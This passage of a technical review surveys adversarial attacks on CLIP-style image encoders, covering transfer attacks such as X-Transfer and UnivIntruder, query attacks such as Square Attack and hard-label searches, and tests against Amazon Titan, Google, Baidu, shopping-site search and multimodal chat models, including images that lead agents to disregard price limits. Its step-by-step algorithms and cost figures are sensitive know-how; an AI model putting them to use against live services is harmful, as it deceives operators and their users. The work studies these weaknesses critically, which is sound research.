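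| Surrogate | ImageBind | OpenCLIP ViT | AudioCLIP, partly trained | OpenCLIP ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | – | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT | 100% | – | 1% | 0% |
| AudioCLIP, partly trained | 0% | 0% | – | 92% |
| OpenCLIP ResNet-50 | 0% | 0% | 88% | – |
| Both OpenCLIP models | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The high figures come from pairs of models that are related in the ways described in the previous section. ImageBind contains an OpenCLIP vision transformer, and the partly trained AudioCLIP is still close to the ResNet-50 CLIP model it started from. Every pair without such a link scored 0% or 1%.

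In the bottom row, the two OpenCLIP columns are white-box results because those models are in the ensemble. The other two victims are each closely related to a model in the ensemble. The row shows that a single perturbation can work against two very different encoders at once, which was not obvious beforehand, but it does not show that an ensemble of two helps against an encoder unrelated to both.

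Amazon's Titan embeddings allowed such a test because nobody outside Amazon knew what the model was based on. In results published in 2024, only 3% of the illusions worked on Titan without further queries.

### A pool of up to 64 surrogates

X-Transfer, the attack by Huang and colleagues, uses many more surrogates and sets itself an easier goal. It averages the untargeted goal from the first section over many images $x$ and $k$ surrogates, to find one universal perturbation that works on all of them:

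$$
\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,f_i(x)\big)\right]
$$

Averaging losses instead of embeddings lets the attacker mix encoders whose embeddings have different numbers of dimensions.

Computing gradients on every surrogate at every step would be slow, so X-Transfer keeps a pool of $N$ encoders and uses only $k$ of them at a time. It chooses them with a rule for the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler must decide which of several slot machines to play while still learning what each one pays. Each encoder gets the score

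$$
R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}
$$

$R_i$ is a running average of the encoder's recent losses. The loss is the similarity that remains between the altered and original images, so a high value means that the perturbation isn't yet fooling this encoder. $n_i$ is the number of times the rule has chosen the encoder, and $n$ is the total number of choices. At each step, the program:

1. adds the current perturbation to a batch of images;
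2. selects the $k$ encoders with the highest scores;
3. updates their running averages and counts;
4. changes the perturbation to reduce their average loss, keeping it within the budget.

The square root keeps the program from neglecting encoders it has rarely tried. After 1,600 choices, an encoder chosen 100 times gets a bonus of 0.38, and one chosen 50 times gets 0.54. The program then ranks the second encoder above the first unless the perturbation is fooling the second better by more than 0.16.

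Huang and colleagues tested the perturbation, with a budget of 12/255, on nine CLIP encoders outside the pools. The table gives the average share of the original performance lost. For retrieval on COCO, performance is how often the correct item ranked first.

| Surrogates in the pool | Zero-shot classification | Finding the caption for an image | Finding the image for a caption |
|---|---|---|---|
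| 1 | 48.4% | 42.3% | 34.5% |
| 16 | 69.2% | 63.7% | 58.8% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 70.1% | 65.7% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 71.8% | 65.8% |

Most of the gain comes with the first 16 surrogates. The bandit rule itself adds little, since choosing encoders at random from the pool of 16 still gave a classification figure of 66.9%. Its main benefit is saving computing time. Using one encoder from the pool per step took 0.3 GPU-days and worked about as well as using all 16, which took 8.0 GPU-days.

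The choice of loss matters more. ETU, an earlier universal attack designed for models like CLIP, uses its own specialised loss. With the same pool of 16 surrogates, that loss reached only 48.2%, slightly less than ETU reached with a single surrogate.

The larger pools may look somewhat better in this test than they would in practice, because they contain close relatives of several of the nine victims, though none of the victims themselves. The pool of 16 contains a model with the same training recipe and dataset as the CLIPA victim. The pool of 64 also contains such relatives of the SigLIP, MetaCLIP and EVA-CLIP victims. The other five victims are OpenAI's original models, whose training data OpenAI never released. Part of the rise from 69.2% to 75.6% may come from closer surrogates rather than from more of them.

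The retrieval figures also depend on altering every test image, so when someone searches for an image by its caption, the whole gallery carries the pattern. An attacker who controls only a few gallery images could not cause a loss of that size.

A visible patch was even more effective, removing 96.0% of zero-shot performance with the largest pool of surrogates and 49.9% with the smallest. However, Huang and colleagues also relaxed the penalty on the patch's size as the pool grew, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from the extra surrogates.

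### X-Transfer's targeted results

All the figures above are for untargeted attacks. Huang and colleagues also tested universal perturbations aimed at ten chosen texts, including sentences such as "The Godzilla is swimming in the harbour." They added the chosen text to the victim model's list of labels and counted an attack as successful if the model ranked that text first. The average success rate over eight datasets was 75.8% with 16 surrogates, 79.7% with 32 and 80.4% with 64. On ImageNet, the rates were 50.1%, 56.0% and 57.2%, respectively.

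These rates are much higher than the 0% and 1% between unrelated encoders in the illusions study. The large number of surrogates probably explains much of the difference. The target in the illusions study was also one of ImageNet's own labels and had to score higher than similar ones, whereas a sentence about Godzilla has no close competitor on a list of car models or traffic signs. A real labelling service would not have the attacker's sentence on its list, so these rates give little indication of how often an attack on one would produce a useful wrong label.

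Search is a fairer test of an attack that targets a chosen sentence, because users can type whatever they like. Huang and colleagues altered one random image at a time and searched 3,900 COCO images for the target text. The altered image ranked 233rd on average with 16 surrogates and 168th with 64, well above the expected position around the middle but still far from the first results. A perturbation that makes the target text score higher than a few hundred labels can still leave the image ranked below well over a hundred photographs, some of which happen to match the text fairly well. A later section describes attacks designed to put an image at the top of many searches.

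### Why CLIP can be a weak surrogate

The victims so far have been CLIP models or their relatives, but many labelling services may instead run ordinary classifiers with a fixed set of labels. *MF-CLIP* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) found that perturbations made on unmodified CLIP transferred less well to such classifiers than those made on an ImageNet-trained model with the same ResNet-50 design, even though CLIP had learned from such varied images.

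They attribute this to narrow margins, meaning small gaps between an image's scores for the correct label and a wrong one. CLIP's training separates captions about everything on the web. Most pairs in a batch have little in common, so training does much less to separate two breeds of cat. In a plot of CLIP's embeddings of pet photographs, cats and dogs formed two clear groups, but the breeds within each group lay close together. A perturbation that crosses a narrow margin in CLIP may still be far from the boundary in a classifier trained to tell breeds apart.

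The proposed remedy is to fine-tune CLIP's image encoder on labelled pictures from the relevant domain, with a loss that demands a wider margin:

$$
L=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\alpha_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\alpha_y+m)}+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{s\cos\alpha_j}}
$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the angle between the image's embedding and a vector that represents class $j$, $y$ is the correct class, and $s$ is a scale factor. Adding $m$ to the correct class's angle makes the match look worse than it is, so training has to bring the embedding closer to that class's vector. A second network then learns to produce perturbations that make the fine-tuned model fail.

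With perturbations limited to 16/255, this method lowered the accuracy of three types of classifier by an average of 53.6, 59.4 and 54.5 percentage points across seven datasets. The best earlier method lowered it by 41.7, 41.8 and 38.3 points. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 57 to 60 points for convolutional classifiers but only 24.9 for a vision transformer, the same gap between architectures as before.

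Much of MF-CLIP's advantage may come from the network that generates the perturbations rather than from the wider margins. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues also gave four rival methods a fine-tuned CLIP surrogate. Against one classifier of flower photographs, the best of these lowered accuracy by 13.8 points, while the full MF-CLIP method lowered it by 46.9.

The attacker also needs more than the paper's term "no-box" suggests. By default, the fine-tuning images are the labelled test images from the same dataset as the victim's training images. The two sets share no images, but they count as completely overlapping in the taxonomy of Suya and colleagues, which is based on distributions rather than individual files.

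X-Transfer's results fit the finding about unmodified CLIP. Even against CLIP victims, an earlier universal attack computed on three ImageNet classifiers removed 50.8% of zero-shot performance, slightly more than the 48.4% X-Transfer removed with a single CLIP surrogate. CLIP models were the better surrogates only when many were used. Xu and colleagues' UnivIntruder, which the next section covers, instead attacks ordinary classifiers using one CLIP model and a list of the classifiers' labels.

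### Subtracting the surrogate's peculiarities

Adding surrogates dilutes the peculiarities of each one. Yu and colleagues instead try to measure the peculiarities of a single surrogate and remove them. Their method, DeBias-Attack, computes one perturbation on the real photograph and a reference perturbation on the average image of the dataset with a little noise added. The average image shows almost nothing recognisable, so a perturbation that works on it presumably exploits the surrogate more than the content. If $a$ is the gradient for the main perturbation and $b$ the gradient for the reference, the corrected direction is

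$$
a-\beta\,\frac{\max(a\cdot b,\,0)}{\|b\|^2}\,b
$$

This subtracts the part of $a$ that points the same way as $b$. With $\beta=0$ it subtracts nothing, and with $\beta=1$ it subtracts all of that part.

Yu and colleagues tested retrieval on Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs, with a budget of 8/255. They counted an attack as successful if it pushed a correct result out of first place. With ALBEF as the surrogate and a CLIP vision transformer as the victim, the attack's success rate when images were used to search for captions rose from 56.9% without the correction to 70.1% at $\beta=0.9$, then fell to 63.9% at $\beta=1$. An attacker who gets no feedback from the victim could not find such a narrow optimum by trial and error, so a gain of 4 to 10 points is a more cautious expectation.

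The correction can also lower the success rate when the surrogate and victim are closely related, because the attack could otherwise exploit the peculiarities they share. When attacks prepared on TCL were used against ALBEF, DeBias-Attack succeeded in 93.4% of cases, and an older method without the correction succeeded in 98.7%.

Attacks often transferred between two CLIP models, and again did better in one direction. Perturbations computed on the vision transformer displaced the correct caption on the convolutional model 83.0% of the time, compared with 70.9% in the reverse direction. These attacks also replaced one word in the text, and a method that changed only the text displaced the correct caption 30.6% and 26.8% of the time, respectively. In most searches the attacker cannot edit what other people type, so an attack on the image alone would presumably succeed less often.

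### Recent tests on multimodal chat models

Much of the newest work on transferring attacks from CLIP models targets chat models that can describe pictures, rather than search services. These attacks still test whether perturbations work on image encoders that the attacker cannot inspect.

Zhao and colleagues reduce the instability of vision-transformer gradients by averaging them over $K$ crops at each step. If one crop's gradient has variance $\sigma^2$ and the crops' random deviations have an average correlation $\bar\rho$, the variance of the average is at most

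$$
\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2
$$

Using more crops shrinks the first term, but not the errors that the crops share. The attack also aims at the embeddings of a target picture and several similar pictures instead of a text embedding, and it uses surrogates with grids of different sizes. These and other changes raised targeted success in the 2026 tests from 40% to 60% on GPT-6 Astra and from 85% to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

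How an attack uses its surrogate models can matter as much as how many it uses. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), which is unrelated to Xu and colleagues' similarly titled UnivIntruder paper, reports an average success rate of 81.4% on leading multimodal models with three CLIP surrogates. With one surrogate, the rate was 60.0%, still higher than the 46.2% an older method reached with three.

A second surrogate made a much larger difference in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which studies attacks that make AI agents disregard price limits. Attacks prepared on either of two surrogates alone succeeded against GPT-4o in 13% and 16% of cases, while attacks prepared on both succeeded in 41%. Adding two more surrogates raised the rate only to 45%. In a preliminary test on separate encoders, success fell from 82% on a CLIP ViT-L/14 to 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. Even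 among CLIP models, a different training recipe can make an attack much less effective.

An attack's success also depends on which CLIP model the attacker uses to prepare it. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) tests patches on infrared images with four CLIP encoders from different developers. Patches computed on OpenAI's model had average success rates of 31% to 51% across the victim models, depending on the images used, while those computed on MetaCLIP reached 13% to 28%. An attacker who cannot query the service cannot directly test which model works better against it.

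## Attacking without the victim's training data

An attacker who cannot query the service has to choose a surrogate model without testing it against the service. For years researchers avoided this problem by giving the attacker a surrogate trained on the victim's dataset, which few real attackers would have. UnivIntruder, an attack by Xu and colleagues, instead uses a downloaded CLIP model, a list of label names and a public set of unrelated images.

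### Why the victim's dataset helps

Using one dataset for both models is convenient because dozens of ready-made classifiers are available for public collections such as ImageNet, so a researcher can take one as the surrogate and the rest as victims. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) acknowledges that its main analysis of transfer, like earlier work, assumes a victim trained on ordinary data from the same distribution.

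Attacks probably also work better when the surrogate and the victim share a dataset. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) reports one explanation, that the weakness comes from the data rather than any particular network. A dataset contains faint patterns that help predict its labels but mean nothing to people. Different networks learn to rely on the same patterns, so a perturbation that imitates those patterns can fool all the networks. The survey also describes an early large-scale study in which untargeted perturbations transferred easily, but targeted ones rarely kept their chosen label. A targeted attack has to imitate the patterns of one particular class, so training the surrogate on different data presumably weakens it more than an untargeted attack.

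In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) questioned whether an attacker would realistically know nothing about a model yet have its exact training data. They point out that companies often say what type of model they use but rarely share their labelled data. In their experiments, the surrogate and victim had the same architecture, but each was trained on its own half-sized dataset, and the number of classes and images the two datasets shared varied. Attacks could be much less successful when the data differed, but success did not rise steadily with either kind of overlap, and the pattern varied between datasets. An attacker who knows only that the surrogate's data are fairly similar to the victim's therefore can't predict how well an attack will work.

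Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, had the same difficulty when they tried to test large companies' models through official APIs. They needed a dataset to train a surrogate but didn't know what data the companies had used. So they built a controlled version of the problem with three two-way tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, and collected images for each task once through Google and once through Bing. Attacks were less effective when the surrogate and victim differed in image source, class balance or architecture.

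### Other substitutes for the data

*Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020) allows the attacker at most a few dozen images from the victim's domain, no queries and no model pretrained on a large dataset. These are too few images to train a surrogate in the usual way, so the attack needs special training methods. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains why the number must stay small. An attacker with about as many samples as the victim was trained on could train a close imitation, which would make the rule against using the training data meaningless.

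Other attacks use images unrelated to the victim's task. In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026), the attacker uses photographs of faces to attack models that identify bird species, and as few as 1,000 images can be enough. The attacker also has pretrained models that differ from the victim in architecture and training data. But this attack queries the victim, so the attacker can get some of the information missing from the images from the victim's answers.

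In their 2023 survey, Suya and colleagues knew of only one successful attack that worked without queries, overlapping data or additional help such as a pretrained model. Nearly every attack "without training data" uses another source of information about the victim's task, as UnivIntruder does with CLIP.

### What UnivIntruder starts with

Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker has one public CLIP model, the complete list of the victim's labels in words, and a rough idea of the task, including the size of the images the victim takes. The attacker also has a public set of labelled images, which may show different things from the victim's training images, but sends no queries and has no model trained on the victim's dataset.

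The goal is demanding, because one universal perturbation has to produce the chosen label, such as "hen", on as many photographs as possible.

The ImageNet-21K images used against ImageNet classifiers come from the parent collection of the victims' training set. Even with the shared classes removed, the two sets may contain similar kinds of photographs. Face images used against bird classifiers differ more from the victims' training data.

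### How label names stand in for the classifier

CLIP can classify images using any list of labels, so the attacker can use it to imitate the victim knowing only the label names. UnivIntruder puts each name into several phrases, such as "a photo of a hen" and "a blurry image of a hen", and averages the phrases' embeddings so that the result depends less on the wording.

An attack could now simply raise the similarity between the altered image and "hen". UnivIntruder instead compares changes. Let $f$ be the image encoder, $g$ the text encoder, $x$ a public image, $y$ the name of what it shows, $\delta$ the perturbation and $R$ a random transformation. The attack computes

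$$
d=f\big(R(x+\delta)\big)-f(x),\qquad d_t=g(y_t)-g(y),\qquad d_j=g(y_j)-g(y)
$$

where $y_t$ is the target label and $y_1,\dots,y_M$ are the victim's other labels. If the public image shows a teapot, $d_t$ is the direction from "teapot" to "hen" in the space of embeddings, and $d$ is the direction in which the perturbation has actually moved the image. The loss is small when the two agree:

$$
L=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(d,d_t)}}{e^{\cos(d,d_t)}+\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{\cos(d,d_j)}}
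$$

The program repeatedly draws a batch of public images, adds the current pattern, randomly transforms the results, and changes the pattern, within the budget, to lower the average loss.

Subtraction is meant to cancel the quirks of the public image set. Suppose all its photographs have a slight blue tint that shifts every image embedding by about the same vector $b$. If the attack used the embeddings themselves, it would partly adapt the pattern to counteract $b$, which would not help on photographs without the tint. In the difference, $b$ appears in both terms and drops out. As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, this works only to the extent that the tint shifts the embeddings of the altered and original images equally.

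The subtraction may also help because it removes much of what all images or all texts have in common before the differences are compared. Even a well-matched image and text have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 in CLIP, partly because image embeddings share features that text embeddings lack.

The formula as published also has no scale factor like CLIP's $t$. The attack pushes the pattern away from each label in proportion to that label's share of the sum. Without a scale factor, a label whose cosine is 0.2 higher than another's has only 1.22 times the weight, whereas a factor of 100 would give it hundreds of millions of times the weight. The attack therefore pushes away from the whole list almost evenly instead of concentrating on the closest competitor. This may be why rewording the labels or adding 1,000 irrelevant ones made so little difference.

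The random transformations rotate, resize, shift and sometimes mirror the altered image, and blank out three rectangles in it. A pattern that works only at one exact position, or only through one small detail, fails under most of these changes. A pattern that still works tends to depend less on the particular CLIP model. It should also be more effective against a service that crops or resizes submitted images.

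### Results on ImageNet

Xu and colleagues tested three competing methods with the same CLIP model as a surrogate, and also with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the victims' training dataset. Logit Margin and FFT compute a separate perturbation for each image. Fang, Kong and colleagues introduced the third method, CGNC, in *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks*. It trains a network to produce perturbations for many target classes, using CLIP's text embeddings to represent what each class means.

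The table gives the share of images that received the target label "hen", averaged over seven families of ImageNet classifiers.

| Attack | ImageNet surrogate, 32/255 | CLIP surrogate, 32/255 | ImageNet surrogate, 16/255 | CLIP surrogate, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit Margin | 40.6% | 9.4% | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| FFT | 65.3% | 11.2% | 16.5% | 4.0% |
| CGNC | 66.9% | 28.2% | 28.5% | 3.8% |
| UnivIntruder | – | 69.7% | – | 30.4% |

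With a perturbation budget of 32/255, the competing attacks lost 31 to 54 percentage points when they used CLIP instead of the ImageNet surrogate. UnivIntruder did slightly better with CLIP than the best competing attack did with a model trained on the victims' data, even though UnivIntruder used the same pattern for every photograph.

The missing training data may not fully explain the rivals' drop in performance, because the two surrogates also differ in architecture. The CLIP model is a vision transformer, while the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 is a convolutional network. Against victims with the standard ViT design, CGNC did much better with CLIP (60.7%) than with the ResNet-50 (27.5%). Against Swin, another transformer design, it did far worse with CLIP (10.7% versus 49.1%).

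UnivIntruder's results also varied with the victim, from 85.1% on MobileNet to 40.8% on the Swin models. When the altered image was not labelled "hen", that label usually still ranked high. It was among the first five labels for 95.5% of images at 32/255 and 68.0% at 16/255.

The larger budget makes the pattern fairly easy to see. Xu and colleagues showed altered images to ten volunteers who knew about adversarial attacks. At 16/255, the volunteers saw no pattern in 64.5% of the images and rated nearly all of them normal. At 32/255, they could see the pattern in most images, though they called only 32.7% of them abnormal. The 69.7% success rate is for the 32/255 pattern, which an attentive person would often notice. The less visible 16/255 pattern has a success rate of 30.4%.

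Success depends as much on the target class as on the budget. Xu and colleagues tried five targets on ImageNet at 32/255. "Hen" had the highest average success, just ahead of "sombrero" (69.1%), "jeans" (67.0%) and "amphibious vehicle" (64.4%), but "Labrador retriever" reached only 23.0%. On CIFAR-100, success ranged from 40.5% for "road" to 93.6% for "bicycle". Xu and colleagues suggest that some classes depend on features, such as particular colours, that a small perturbation can't easily imitate.

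### What each part contributes

Xu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which ones matter. The averages below cover the four victim model families they tested this way: ResNet, VGG, MobileNet and ViT.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96.7% | 94.8% | 73.0% |
| Embeddings instead of differences | 97.0% | 86.9% | 57.8% |
| Target label only | 75.3% | 71.8% | 18.8% |
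| No random transformations | 41.7% | 42.3% | 5.2% |

The random transformations contribute most on all three datasets. They aren't specific to CLIP or to attacks without training data, and attackers had long used similar ones to keep a perturbation from overfitting its surrogate. So UnivIntruder's large lead over other methods using the same CLIP model doesn't come only from its new use of text. Testing every method with the same transformations would show how much of the lead comes from the text.

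The list of other labels matters much more on ImageNet than on the two smaller datasets, probably because ImageNet has many similar classes. An image pushed towards "hen" alone also moves towards "cock" and "partridge", and may be classified as one of these instead. CIFAR-10 has only one bird class, and the target in that experiment was "ship".

Taking differences did not help on CIFAR-10 and helped moderately on the other datasets. In a further test on CIFAR-100, it mattered more as Xu and colleagues reduced the number of public images. This fits the explanation about dataset quirks, since a small collection is more likely to be lopsided.

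They also replaced the default CLIP surrogate, which had an average success rate of 69.7% on ImageNet. The average was 65.0% with ImageBind and 51.5% with SigLIP. ImageBind uses OpenCLIP's image and text encoders unchanged, so its result is effectively a test of a second OpenCLIP model. With SigLIP, success on the ViT victims fell from 63.4% to 14.7%. The method therefore doesn't depend on one particular surrogate, but an attacker who can't query the victim may not find out that they picked a less suitable one.

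### Four image search services

Xu and colleagues took a random sample of 100 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, added the pattern for "hen" with a budget of 16/255, and submitted them by hand to Google, Baidu and two Chinese shopping sites, Taobao and JD. They published the results in October 2025 but probably ran the tests earlier, since they released a first version of the paper in May of that year.

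| Service | All counted hits | Hens only | Best rival attack, all counted hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 53% | over 40% | 12% |
| Taobao | 68% | over 40% | 16% |
| JD | 79% | over 40% | 21% |
| Baidu | 84% | over 40% | 23% |

The first column includes looser matches, such as a purse with a hen-like pattern or any other bird. In one published example, an altered photograph of a spider brought up pheasants on both shopping sites, and one of a siamang, a kind of ape, brought up a duck on JD. These results are clearly wrong and clearly caused by the attack, but they would be of little use to an attacker who wanted to promote a particular product.

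The rates for hens alone may be barely above 40%, so as many as 43 of the 84 successes on Baidu could be objects or animals that only resemble hens. On Google, the rate that includes lookalikes is only 53%, so the rate for hens alone must be close to it.

Some hits may not be caused by the attack. A random sample of ImageNet photographs includes birds, and a search engine may correctly return other birds for a photograph of a bird. Xu and colleagues don't report a hit rate for the unaltered photographs, but the weakest rival attack scored between 6% and 9% on each service, so accidental hits are unlikely to account for much more than that.

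The differences between services are less certain than they appear in the table. With 100 photographs, chance could move Google's figure by about ten points in either direction and Baidu's by about seven. Google's result is clearly lower than Baidu's, but JD and Baidu may be equally vulnerable. The paper is also inconsistent about JD, giving a rate of around 70% elsewhere.

The figure of more than 40% for hens alone is higher than the 30.4% that the same attack achieved on ImageNet classifiers at this budget, but this doesn't show that commercial search is easier to fool. Any breed of chicken counts under the strict measure, whereas an ImageNet classifier that answers "cock" instead of "hen" counts as a failure.

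These results also don't show that any of the services uses CLIP. None of the four companies disclosed its model to Xu and colleagues. They inferred from the results that Google, Taobao and JD first locate an object in the picture, while Baidu classifies the whole image. They suggest that Baidu's model may be closer to CLIP, which would explain its higher rate. But the attack also works on ordinary ImageNet classifiers unrelated to CLIP, so its success can't reveal which kind of model a service runs.

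### How far the claim of "no training data" holds

UnivIntruder needs neither the victim's training images nor a model trained on them. It still needs the victim's list of labels, and having this list made a very large difference on ImageNet.

Real attackers may not have such a list of classes. Richards and colleagues noted in 2021 that Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition, gave only a minimum number of classes for many of its models and didn't list them all. They also gave the example of patients who fake pain to obtain drugs. These patients might want to fool a hospital's pain-detection system but wouldn't know which of many medical definitions of pain the hospital had used.

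The live tests suggest that the exact list matters less than this implies. Xu and colleagues did not have the search services' categories, and used the pattern from their ImageNet experiment. The 1,000 ImageNet labels evidently worked well enough as a substitute for those categories. The attacker may need only a broad set of plausible alternatives to the target, which anyone can write down for everyday objects, though it is harder for a specialised task.

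Xu and colleagues also tested the attack on a specialised task, recognising 83 celebrities. Label names worked poorly because CLIP's text encoder encodes too little about what most of these people look like. Replacing each name with the embedding of a single photograph of the person worked better, and with four photographs per person the success rate exceeded 90%. But those photographs came from the victim's training dataset, so this was hardly an attack without training data. An attacker could presumably use other photographs of the same celebrities, but the experiment did not test that. The program also warped the pattern to fit each face, so the pattern was not quite fixed.

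CLIP is the largest substitute for the victim's training data, because its own training data almost certainly overlaps with the victim's. UnivIntruder shows that an attacker doesn't have to collect such data for each new victim, although someone still had to collect it in the first place.

### Replications and later tests

The image-search tests covered one target on one occasion, and no one appears to have published a repeat of them. That target was the most successful of the five on ImageNet. If the services respond to different targets as ImageNet classifiers do, a target like "Labrador retriever" would have done much worse.

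The services may also have changed. Xu and colleagues reported their findings to the companies, which may have responded, and search engines replace their models without announcing it. *One Attack to Fool Them All*, which tests attacks on multimodal chat models, warns against assuming that a result for one version of a model holds for other versions in the same family. This applies at least as much to search engines, because nobody outside the company knows which version of a model is running.

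The closest to a replication is a test on chat models. Xu and colleagues asked three of them what was in each altered photograph, again with "hen" as the target and a budget of 16/255. They counted an answer as a success if it named a hen, even if it also named the real subject. The success rates were 80% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 64% for GPT-4 and 54% for GPT-4o. Only 16% of GPT-4o's answers named the hen alone. Another 24% described the hen as an unnatural layer over the picture and did not count as successes.

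Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, used UnivIntruder as a baseline for their own universal attack. With the same budget, UnivIntruder succeeded on 17.9% of new photographs against GPT-4o, 21.1% against Gemini 2.0 and 10.9% against Claude. A simpler universal attack that they adapted for the comparison succeeded on 38.0%, 36.8% and 8.7%, respectively.

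The fall from 54% to 17.9% on GPT-4o doesn't refute the original result, because the two teams measured different things. Lu and colleagues used 100 target pictures instead of one easy class, and counted a success when the model's caption for the altered photograph was similar enough to its caption for the target picture. UnivIntruder's target is a text, so it could match a picture's caption only indirectly. They also computed each pattern from only 20 photographs, far fewer than UnivIntruder normally uses. Still, their figures are a better guide to results for an arbitrary target than the figures for "hen".

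*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) later tested an untargeted transfer attack on a different Baidu product, a cloud API for image recognition that can assign more than 100,000 labels. The attack used an Inception-v3 classifier as its surrogate and 60 photographs. It beat the rival methods by at least five percentage points, both at removing the correct label from first place and at removing it from the top five. This adds to the evidence that perturbations computed on public models can affect Baidu's services. However, the attack didn't aim for a particular label or use a CLIP model, so it can't confirm the 84% that Xu and colleagues reported for Baidu's image search.

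## Attacks that learn from the service's answers

The number of queries that a query attack needs depends on what the service returns and on what the attacker wants.

### Random search on embeddings and scores

Square Attack, which Maksym Andriushchenko and three colleagues published in 2020, needs a number that measures progress, but no gradient. It works by trial and error:

1. Start from a pattern that raises or lowers every colour value by the full perturbation budget ε.
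2. Pick a square at a random position and, separately for red, green and blue, choose at random whether to raise or lower the whole square by ε.
3. Send the new image to the service and compute the loss from its answer.
4. Keep the square if the loss fell, and otherwise restore the previous pattern.
5. Repeat, using smaller squares as the attack goes on.

A square of 50 by 50 pixels contains 7,500 colour values, so a single query tests a change to thousands of values at once.

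In their illusions study, Zhang and colleagues used Square Attack to make images match a text of the attacker's choice. The service returns the embedding of each altered image. The attacker computes its cosine similarity to the target text, $s_t$, and to the text of every other label, $s_y$, and looks for a low value of

$$
-s_t+\log\sum_{y}e^{s_y}
$$

This rewards the target for gaining on its competitors. (The published formula has a minus sign before the logarithm, which would reward similarity to the other labels too. The accompanying text describes the opposite, so the sign is probably a misprint.)

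They first tested the attack on two open-weight models, ImageBind and AudioCLIP, without using the models' gradients. With a budget of 16/255 and a limit of 100,000 queries per image, it succeeded on 98% of images against ImageBind, using 18,942 queries on average, and on 100% against AudioCLIP, using 4,112 on average.

These attacks succeeded only narrowly because they stopped as soon as the chosen label ranked first. On ImageBind, the altered images had an average similarity of 0.26 to the chosen text, compared with 0.29 for ordinary photographs and their correct labels. Using all 100,000 queries raised the average to 0.37, far below the white-box attack's 0.96. A similarity of 0.26 is enough for the chosen label to outrank others that mostly don't fit the picture, but probably too low for the image to rank highly in a search.

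### The attack on Amazon's Titan embeddings

Zhang and colleagues built their own zero-shot classifier on embeddings from Amazon's Titan model, using ImageNet's labels. They therefore tested Amazon's live model, but not a labelling product in use. They published the results in 2024, when Amazon charged $0.00006 per image.

| Starting image | Success rate | Average queries | Average cost per image |
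|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 30% | 20,919 | $1.26 |
| Result of a transfer attack | 42% | 18,019 | $1.08 |

The real cost was probably higher, because the averages seem to leave out failed attempts. If the 70% of images that failed had each used the full limit of 100,000 queries, the overall average would be at least 70,000. Each of those failures would cost $6. Including them, each success would cost about $15 when starting from the original photograph and about $9 when starting from a transfer attack's result.

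Prices also vary between providers. Zhang and colleagues note that Google charged $0.0025 per image for a similar service. At that price, 20,919 queries would have cost about $52.

The experiment used only 50 photographs, so the two success rates correspond to 15 and 21 images. A difference of six could easily be due to chance, though it also has a plausible explanation. Only 3% of the transfer attack's results fooled Titan on their own, but Zhang and colleagues believe the others had at least moved closer to the target, which left less distance for the queries to cover.

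Square Attack can also use a labelling service's scores if the service reports the score the attacker needs. An attacker who only wants to remove the correct label can watch its score fall, because that label starts at the top of the list. But if the service lists only the top five labels, an attacker who wants the label "wolf" can't see its score while it ranks sixth or lower.

### Measuring distance with labels alone

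If the service returns only its top label, the attacker can still obtain a number by measuring how strong a perturbation must be before the label changes. Let $d$ be a direction that contains +1 or −1 for every colour value, and let $r$ be the strength with which the attacker adds it to the image $x$. If $F$ gives the service's label and $y$ is the correct one, the distance to the decision boundary is

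$$
g(d)=\min\{r>0:\ F(x+r\,d)\ne y\}
$$

Every entry of $d$ is +1 or −1, so each colour value changes by $r$. The attack succeeds once it finds a direction with $g(d)\le\varepsilon$.

Each query can halve the range in which the boundary lies. If a dog photograph keeps its label at a strength of 32/255 but loses it at 64/255, the attacker tries 48/255 next. About eight queries can narrow the full range of 255 levels to one.

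Comparing directions takes even fewer queries. If the best direction so far changes the label at 40/255, the attacker tries a new direction at just under 40/255. The new direction is better if the service returns a wrong label, and usually isn't if the label is still correct.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how earlier methods search for a better direction. RayS starts with +1 for every colour value. It flips the signs in one half of the list of values, then the other half, then each quarter, and so on, keeping every flip that brings the boundary closer. ADBA, a later method, saves queries by comparing two flips at a time without measuring each distance exactly.

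Their own attack, DPAttack, starts from a better direction. It divides the photograph into small blocks and separates each block into coarse and fine patterns, as JPEG compression does. It generates random noise with a similar mix of coarse and fine patterns and uses the signs of that noise as the starting direction. This takes no queries. Liu and colleagues found that models tend to be most sensitive to the kinds of pattern that vary most within ordinary photographs. On a ResNet-50, changing the label took an average strength of about 20/255 along this direction, compared with about 90/255 along ADBA's.

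DPAttack also flips whole runs of neighbouring values that have the same sign. On ImageNet pictures, this reduces the number of units to search from about 150,000 to between 6,000 and 20,000. Splitting the values into fixed halves and quarters cuts across these runs, so a single flip can combine helpful changes with harmful ones that cancel them out.

### Results on CLIP and on four labelling services

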